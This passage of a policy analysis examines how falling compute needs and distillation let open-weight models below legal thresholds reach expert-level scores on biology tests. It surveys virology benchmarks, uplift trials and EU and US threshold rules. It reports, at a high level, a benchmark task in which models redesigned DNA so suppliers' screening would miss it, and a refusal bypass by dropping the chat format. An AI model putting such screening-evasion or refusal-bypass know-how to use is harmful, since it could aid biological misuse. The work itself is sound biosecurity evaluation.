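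These figures are well above the older ones still in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement a year, citing a 2024 study. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It covered only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023.

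| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training; author's judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing models; author's judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× | 27 months |

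The last column is calculated from the central rates. Since the state thresholds are ten times the EU's, it also shows roughly how long a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP would take to become achievable at 10^25. About a year is a plausible guess, though the ranges allow for anything from a few months to several years.

Barnett concludes that a compute threshold meant to cover dangerous models would have to keep falling. If it fell tenfold a year, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^23 in two years, the level at which the Commission already treats most language models as general-purpose. The Act's strictest duties would then apply to nearly everyone who trains a sizeable language model.

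### Why small developers may gain less

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% of the compute on a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If gains grow with scale in this way, part of what looks like steady invention is the effect of using more compute on a few good ideas.

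*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found evidence of this when it compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to the Epoch AI essay, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure is very uncertain. Patel and Han's results suggest the same pattern. If their two gains multiply, efficiency at 10^19 FLOP improved about 44-fold in six years, which is less than twofold a year.

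Because these methods work best at scale, they raise less concern about hobbyists and small university groups than about the developers of the models in the previous section's table. Most of those models used between 2 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the legal thresholds but still very large, so their developers should get most of the methods' benefit.

The newest data come from OpenAI, a closed company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining and before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute and better methods both reduce this error, so the acceleration does not show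 how much efficiency has improved. Even if better methods explain most of it, other developers can't use those methods until they are known outside the company, though they may be able to train on the resulting models' output.

### Leading and catching up

The estimates for leading models and for catching up measure different things. For leading models, researchers want to know how much further a given amount of compute goes than it did a year ago toward capabilities that no model has yet had. Distillation doesn't help much with this because there is no stronger model to act as the teacher. According to the Epoch AI essay, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best existing capabilities with less compute, but using another 10^25 FLOP for distillation won't exceed them. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their 2025 estimate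 because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and distillation also relies on compute used elsewhere.

A developer who is catching up can train a model on the outputs of existing ones, which is called distillation. The developer also knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to read how others reached it. Scher argues that estimates of how quickly training compute requirements fall should include distilled models, since later developers will naturally use whatever models exist. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It also wrote much longer answers, so the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

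Critics of Scher's post objected that its estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, and that a few inefficient models might have distorted them. For example, Grok 3 reached one score level with a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, a drop that is unlikely to reflect a week of scientific progress. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Developers of recent models may also have tuned them to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend. One critic still expected the compute needed for a particular high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is close to Scher's median.

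The catch-up rate is the one that matters for compute thresholds. Legislators who accept that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute still need to know how soon models trained with less will have them. The leading-edge estimates probably overstate that time.

### Puri's study of smaller models

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions fell about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. To estimate the size needed for a given score, Puri took all the models that had beaten it by a certain date and recorded the size at the 25th percentile, so that a quarter of them were smaller. Puri seems to have gathered the data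 around May 2025, so the year is probably 2024–25.

A model's size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it, which was also a problem with the leaderboard that Hooker cited. Puri also acknowledges that many developers probably tune their models to do well on such tests. The study is better evidence that capable models now fit on cheap hardware than that they take little compute to train.

Puri then simulated the computing power needed for several kinds of crime and manipulation: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a network of fake accounts spreading disinformation, fake nude images for extortion, and phone scams with cloned voices. Ten NVIDIA V100s, an older chip available second-hand, would have been enough for any of them. The simulations assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the work, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. None of the simulated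 harms was biological. Fraud and disinformation depend on producing large amounts of passable text or images, which small models do well. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need less help, but it would have to be much more reliable. Puri notes that they would also need access to a laboratory.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. These three companies developed three of the six models in the earlier table. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

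Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as standard practice. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The Epoch AI essay also concludes that distillation only partly explains DeepSeek's rapid progress in 2025.

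The efficiency estimates give some support to the view that distillation only partly explains how models trained with less compute become capable. Ho and colleagues found a sixfold annual improvement after excluding the models they knew to be distilled, and in an appendix they reported similar rates with those models included. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because developers often don't disclose distillation and some distilled models must have stayed in the sample. Still, better data and methods could plausibly account for most of the Chinese developers' progress.

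The answer affects how governments could respond. If the official is right, American companies could slow the spread of capability by detecting customers who collect their models' answers in bulk and closing their accounts. Closing accounts would do little to slow improvements in data and training methods, many of which the Chinese developers publish.

### What limits distillation, and which limits matter for biology

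Distillation has limits. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained students of many sizes and derived a formula for how well they would predict text. When a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If the teacher is too much stronger than the student, the student can turn out worse than it would with a weaker teacher. If a developer also has to train the teacher, and only for a single student, ordinary training is generally a better use of compute. But strong open-weight teachers are free to download, so this last limit rarely applies.

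Small models also have limited room for facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of information per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in the training data. With 100 appearances, capacity fell by about half. At the higher rate, a model with 30 billion parameters could hold about 7.5 gigabytes, which is a lot of text, so rare facts are likely to be missing mainly because they appeared too seldom in the training data. OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models show the effect of size. On SimpleQA, which contains short and often obscure factual questions, the version with 117 billion parameters answered 17% correctly without looking anything up, and the version with 21 billion answered 7% correctly.

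A model trained with little compute can still be large. Kimi K2 took only slightly more compute to train than the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example would, but its trillion parameters can store far more facts. The limit on storage therefore constrains models that run on a laptop much more than it constrains the larger models below the AI Act's threshold.

Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, makes up for much of the missing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone has written it down and the search finds it. But the model has to identify what to search for and choose which of several conflicting sources to rely on. Retrieval also doesn't supply practical knowledge that experienced people have never written down.

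Skills transfer less evenly than benchmark averages suggest. Boizard and colleagues trained some student models only on mathematics problems. The smallest scored 8% on open-ended general questions when trained on reasoning, and 32% when trained on plain answers to the same problems. At 14 billion parameters, the difference had nearly disappeared. The larger students still trailed the teacher by more on open-ended work than on multiple-choice questions.

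Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. At 97% per step, the figure is about 5%. Some mistakes in real tasks can be caught and corrected, so the true gap should be narrower. But a student that nearly matches its teacher on short questions may still be much worse at a project lasting weeks.

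For biology, the limit on stored facts is probably the least important of these. Much biological knowledge is published, so a model can retrieve it, and repeating what a person could have found with a search engine gives little uplift. A model would give more uplift by working out why an experiment had failed or by keeping a complicated project on course, but distilled models seem weakest at such long, open-ended tasks. Closed models also refuse many dangerous questions, so a student model trained on their ordinary output would gain general scientific skill but get few examples of answers to those questions.

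These limits give reason to expect that biological capability will spread more slowly than benchmark scores do, but the studies do not show how much more slowly. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used lean towards mathematics and reasoning. When the compute needed for a given score on their scale falls tenfold, the compute needed for a given level of help with laboratory work may fall much less.

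## Biological capability in open models below the thresholds

General benchmarks cannot show whether models trained with less compute now give real help with dangerous laboratory work. That requires biology tests, which developers and outside testers have run on quite a few open-weight models, some trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. How worrying the results are depends a good deal on what each test measures.

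A model may answer hard questions about laboratory work, such as why a virus failed to grow. It may also complete design work on a computer, such as dividing a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make. Neither ability guarantees uplift, because a person still has to do the physical work and may not know what to ask. Uplift in a real laboratory is the most important thing to measure for preventing an attack, but measuring it is slow and expensive, so most results for open models concern questions and computer tasks.

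### What the biology tests measure

Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, including growing cells, altering viral genes and working out why an experiment went wrong. The test focuses on methods with both good and bad uses and leaves out openly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, and SecureBio reported that none of its experts had done better.

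The experts' average is low partly because the scoring is strict. A question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with n statements right is:

pⁿ

With five statements, a person who judges 74% of them correctly would score about 22%, while someone who judges 88% correctly would score about 53%. The gap between virologists and the best models may therefore reflect a moderate difference in judgement that the scoring magnifies.

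SecureBio has written similar tests for other areas. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology requires written answers that draw on very rare expert knowledge. In all of these tests, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it clearly. A novice in a laboratory might not notice the problem or have the manual skill to fix it.

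For ABC-Bench, SecureBio gave AI models software tools and three tasks related to assembling viral DNA. The models had to design DNA fragments that would join correctly, redesign fragments so that suppliers' safety screening would miss them, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median PhD biologist on all three. The screening task was hardest for the models, which SecureBio attributes to the lack of a published method to copy.

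The biologists' scores are a weak baseline because all three tasks involved programming and the participants' coding ability varied widely. SecureBio also checked the robot task in a real laboratory, where a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. But ABC-Bench does not test obtaining materials, growing a virus or any later step. The accompanying paper, *ABC-Bench* (2026), describes the tasks as tests of capabilities already documented in public literature.

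SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score using the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that refusals lower a model's score, so some newer models with added safeguards score below older ones from the same company. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the index may understate what such a model can do. The index also cannot show whether a person would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help, because it is based on benchmarks.

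### Trials with people

The largest laboratory trial found little gain for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work on tasks that modelled a viral genetics workflow, either with language models or in a control group that could use the internet. Across the tasks, people with models succeeded an estimated 1.42 times as often, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a substantial gain. People with models did noticeably better at growing cells and tended to progress faster, but wrong answers from the models sometimes held them up.

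Results from a much smaller trial are consistent with this. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with a language model did slightly better, but ten people are far too few to establish a difference.

The gains are much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight benchmarks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so a model's own benchmark score can overstate how well a novice would do with its help.

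Trained biologists also do better on written tasks with a model's help. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists worked on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled experts' scores on a written virus reconstruction task.

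Both laboratory trials recruited novices. A trained biologist could ask better questions, spot a wrong answer sooner and carry out the advice, so the weak results for novices may not hold for the people closest to being able to make a weapon. Most of this research used leading closed models, so it supports claims about cheaper open-weight models only indirectly.

### The largest open models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on SecureBio's tests. All 13 beat the expert reference scores on MBCT and HPCT. The table shows some of these results alongside those from Meta's earlier tests of four open models. Its entry for Muse Glimmer is the lowest score among the 13 models, so Muse Glimmer's actual score is at least that high.

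| Open-weight model | Molecular biology (MBCT) | Human pathogens (HPCT) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 33% | 31% | SecureBio |
| Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 60.0% | Reflection AI |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.0% | 60.0% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | 48.5% | 61.0% | Reflection AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4% | 48.1% | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8% | 39.4% | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5% | 33.2% | Meta |
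| Muse Glimmer | at least 43.2% | at least 48.3% | Reflection AI |
| Code World Model | 32.7% | 31.2% | Meta |

Meta's figures have margins of error of six to nine points, and the two companies may have used different versions of HPCT. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

On 107 text-only questions from a newer version of VCT, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Beam 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. In designing DNA fragments, GLM-5.2 and two other models passed every attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten test sequences at least once in three tries. Evading screening was again harder. Kimi K3 had the best average score, at 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. A jury of three of the tested models graded that task, so the ranking deserves some caution. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

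Reflection AI also ran one of the few trials of open models with human participants. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot really establish that, because it had no group working without a model. It compares two open models, and part of the difference between them may arise because Beam refuses more often than Kimi K3. The one high score is hard to dismiss, since an attack needs only one capable person, but it might equally reflect a participant who was unusually good at this kind of task.

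It is often unclear whether a large open model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining Reflection AI's Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, based on 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, and reinforcement learning then used 10,500 chips for four weeks. If both stages used their chips equally efficiently, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient, which would lower the total, but other training stages would raise it, so Beam could be on either side of the threshold.

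### Models below 10^25 FLOP

The best evidence about a model probably well below the EU's threshold comes from tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it scored 40.7% on text-only VCT questions, compared with 22% for experts. It also scored far above the expert references on MBCT and HPCT.

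Two larger models in the same comparison did worse than gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7% on the VCT questions and Llama 4 Maverick scored 27.3%, only a little above the experts. Qwen3-Coder uses 35 billion parameters per token and Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion, compared with 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-Coder would have needed about 48 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 4 Maverick about 98 trillion. Few developers use nearly that much text, so both models are probably below the threshold too. Training data and methods probably explain more of the difference in scores than size does, which makes it hard to predict a model's biology score from its training compute.

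In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded that even a version of gpt-oss altered for misuse was less capable in biology than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of biological capability. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss might raise biological capability marginally but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model.

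The conclusion applied to a particular time, and the comparison with o3 is not very reassuring, since o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on VCT. Newer open models have also improved. The highest HPCT score was 48.1% in Meta's comparison, for gpt-oss-120b, and 61% in Reflection AI's.

Meta and Reflection AI both assessed risk relative to existing open models. Meta released Code World Model after finding that it added no risk beyond what those models already posed. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" because the model made no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. Each judgement may be right by this standard, but if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, biological capability can rise a long way in small steps without anyone finding a material increase.

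Developers also disagree about which version of an open model to test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model should be judged by what a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training. On that view, the same score is more concerning for an open model than for a closed one whose developer controls its use. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate this worst case. Meta did not assess deliberate retraining for misuse because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

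### Models of about 30 billion parameters

Meta built Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, for programming. At that size, it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. It scored 23.8% on text-only VCT questions, 31.2% on HPCT and 32.7% on MBCT. All three scores are about the same as the expert references, and Meta found that the model generally did no better than its larger rivals. A model that fits on a single powerful computer can therefore match experts on these questions, though Meta did not test whether it could complete the ABC-Bench tasks or help a person in a laboratory.

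Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has about 29.6 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from its larger Muse Spark model to run on consumer hardware, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. In Reflection AI's tests, it scored at least 48.3% on HPCT and 43.2% on MBCT, well above Code World Model and the experts. Those scores are roughly level with gpt-oss-120b's in Meta's tests, though Muse Glimmer has about a quarter of the parameters.

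This is some of the most direct evidence that distilled models can keep a good deal of biological knowledge, even though small models can store fewer facts. It does not show how much of the knowledge came from distillation, because Meta could also have used better training data. Muse Glimmer and Code World Model have different purposes, so the gap between them is a poor measure of progress at this size.

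Two models are not enough to show how biological capability changes with size. Qwen3-Coder's results suggest that general benchmarks cannot show this either, because the model is strong at programming but only slightly better than experts at virology questions. There is even less evidence on uplift, since none of the trials described above gave novices or biologists a model of this size and compared them with people who had only the internet.

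### Refusals by open models

Open-weight models also tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests than closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 shortly after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weak safeguards but doesn't measure biological capability.

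SecureBio found a similar pattern with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the 52 models tested refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous prompts. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Reflection AI later found higher refusal rates in three open models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Newer models account for some of the difference from SecureBio's results, but gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025, so the scoring or the selection of models must also have differed.

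Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection once a model's weights are public, and users can bypass some refusals with very little effort. In *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Turner (2026) describes a weekend project by Caleb DeLeeuw on five small models. Gemma 4 refused 65 of 75 prompts in its usual chat format and none without that format. Refusals may deter casual users, but they are a poor guide to what a determined user could obtain.

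### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models reliably reached each level of capability a fixed time after closed ones, legislators could use the closed models as an early warning. Estimates of that delay vary. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading US models, while Turner reports an estimate of about four months from Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills.

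| Estimate, all from 2026 | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, by June | Best open and closed models, general index | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-year | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

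CAISI's method treats models like students sitting the same exam. It assumes that the chance of model i solving task j depends on the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fits these values to the test results and then looks for an earlier US model with a similar θ. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the match was GPT-5, which was released about eight months before it.

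The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's reported results, its model looked about as good as US models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen, such as a private programming benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%.

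Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it beats that model in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the benchmark data. A stricter rule would give a longer delay. All of the estimates also depend on release dates, and companies with closed models sometimes hold back their best ones, so open models are probably even further behind the most capable systems in existence.

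None of these figures measures how long open models lag behind closed ones in biology. CAISI's science questions include some biology but do not test laboratory troubleshooting, and AISI warns against applying its results beyond hacking. The lag could be longer in biology if developers of open models train mainly for programming and mathematics. It could also be shorter, because companies with closed models have a reason to make them refuse dangerous biology questions, and those refusals lower the models' scores.

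The SecureBio tests allow a rough direct comparison between open and closed models. The pre-release GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026 with its biological content filters off, scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on World-Class Biology. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish the weights at the end of July, scored 59.3%, 60.0% and 47.9% on the same tests when Reflection AI ran them. Different testers and settings could account for a few points either way. Still, the best open models do not seem to be much further behind on biology questions than they are in general. The trials with people offer no comparable figures for laboratory work.

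### The sceptics' reading and the reply

A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still doubt that open models make an attack more likely. Peppin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that studies in this area were immature and often speculative, and that existing models posed no immediate risk. Later results give that view some support. Models had outscored experts on VCT by 2025, yet Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit when novices used models from that year in a laboratory. In Reflection AI's trial, most people could not produce a plan that earned any points. On this view, knowledge was never the main obstacle, so a model that supplies more of it does not make the difficult parts easier.

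Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that sceptics exaggerate its importance. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, for guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the instructions accurate.

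Brent and McKelvey make a good case that models can put into words much of the knowledge that others call tacit. But their evidence comes from conversations with models, and the laboratory trials suggest that novices often fail to carry out good instructions well. A bomb-maker's success with chemistry may also not carry over to viruses, which a person has to keep alive and free of contamination.

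The laboratory results are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they may appear. The interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues includes a doubling of the success rate, which would matter a great deal if many people tried. The trial also tested only novices, using models that are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's results suggest that trained biologists can gain substantially, at least on paper. The evidence has not shown a large benefit for novices, but it does not establish that there is no benefit.

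Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose argument Turner summarises, has a more practical reply. Götting ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers: reasoning from first principles, benchmarks, uplift studies with people, and an actual incident. A large uplift study can cost millions and may be out of date when the next model appears, while anyone with access can repeat a benchmark cheaply. Götting also argues that wrongly declaring a model safe does far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous, so waiting for uplift studies is itself risky. These are reasons to take high benchmark scores seriously as a warning, but they do not make the scores evidence of uplift.

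Götting proposes recording in detail how participants use a model during an uplift study, including the mistakes it failed to prevent. Researchers could then look for benchmark questions that the model got wrong for the same reason and that newer models get right. If those questions predicted people's success in the laboratory, testers could run them on every new open-weight model, including small ones that would never justify a trial. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models, and detailed records from such trials could help show whether such questions predict laboratory success.

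## Changing how compute is counted for distilled models

A legislature could cover more of these models and keep training compute as the test by either changing what counts towards the total or lowering the threshold. New York's legislature tried changing the count in June 2025. Its original RAISE Act covered some distilled models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 ended that coverage.

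### New York's deleted clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The definition also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation meant "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

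The clause would have covered fewer developers than this suggests, because the act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have been exempt. The clause mainly concerned large companies that release small versions of their own leading models, as Meta did when it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. It could have mattered a great deal to those companies, because the original act prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from a biological weapon.

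The $5 million minimum was also hard to apply. The student model in the earlier example, with 30 billion parameters and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training, would need about 1.9 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40% of full speed. At about $2.70 an hour, that would cost $5 million, so the same model could be above or below the minimum depending on the rental price when training began. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar minimum excludes larger and larger training runs.

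The act counted only the cost of the "final training run". If a developer trained a model on ordinary text and then on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, a regulator could have counted both stages or only the second, which would have cost around $3,400.

Hochul did not mention distillation in her stated reason for the changes. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then agreed to a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores, that adopted much of California's text. California's law has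 no distillation clause, so the compromise probably removed New York's. The removal is weak evidence about whether the clause would have worked.

### Copied weights and copied answers

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a rule for modified models, but it applied to copies of a model's weights. In the late text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations had made a new covered model and took on the duties for it. A copy with less fine-tuning could remain a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty suits open-weight models because it makes a developer consider before release what others might do with the weights.

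The derivative rule became weaker during drafting. The June 2024 version, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The later text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the new text excluded a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to remove its refusals. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, only fine-tuning runs between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a derivative.

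Neither version covered ordinary distillation, because a student model has its own weights and so is not a copy of its teacher, however much it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

The EU makes a similar distinction. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. A developer that trains on a teacher model's answers does not have to include the compute used to train the teacher, but must include the compute used to generate the answers unless they are publicly accessible. This includes discarded answers, so a developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

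Under a separate European Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For GLM-5, which was trained with about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is roughly 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the strictest duties.

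The Commission accepts that few current modifications use a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third rule is therefore likely to miss the low-compute modifications that matter most for misuse, such as removing refusals or adding specialist training in virology.

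The guidelines are less clear about companies that distil their own models. They treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could perhaps argue that a small student model counts as the same model as the systemic-risk model it was distilled from. But a student with its own large pretraining run looks much more like a new model.

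Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicator for general-purpose models, but it dates the guidelines to 2026, so the Commission may have revised some details of these rules.

### Three totals for one student

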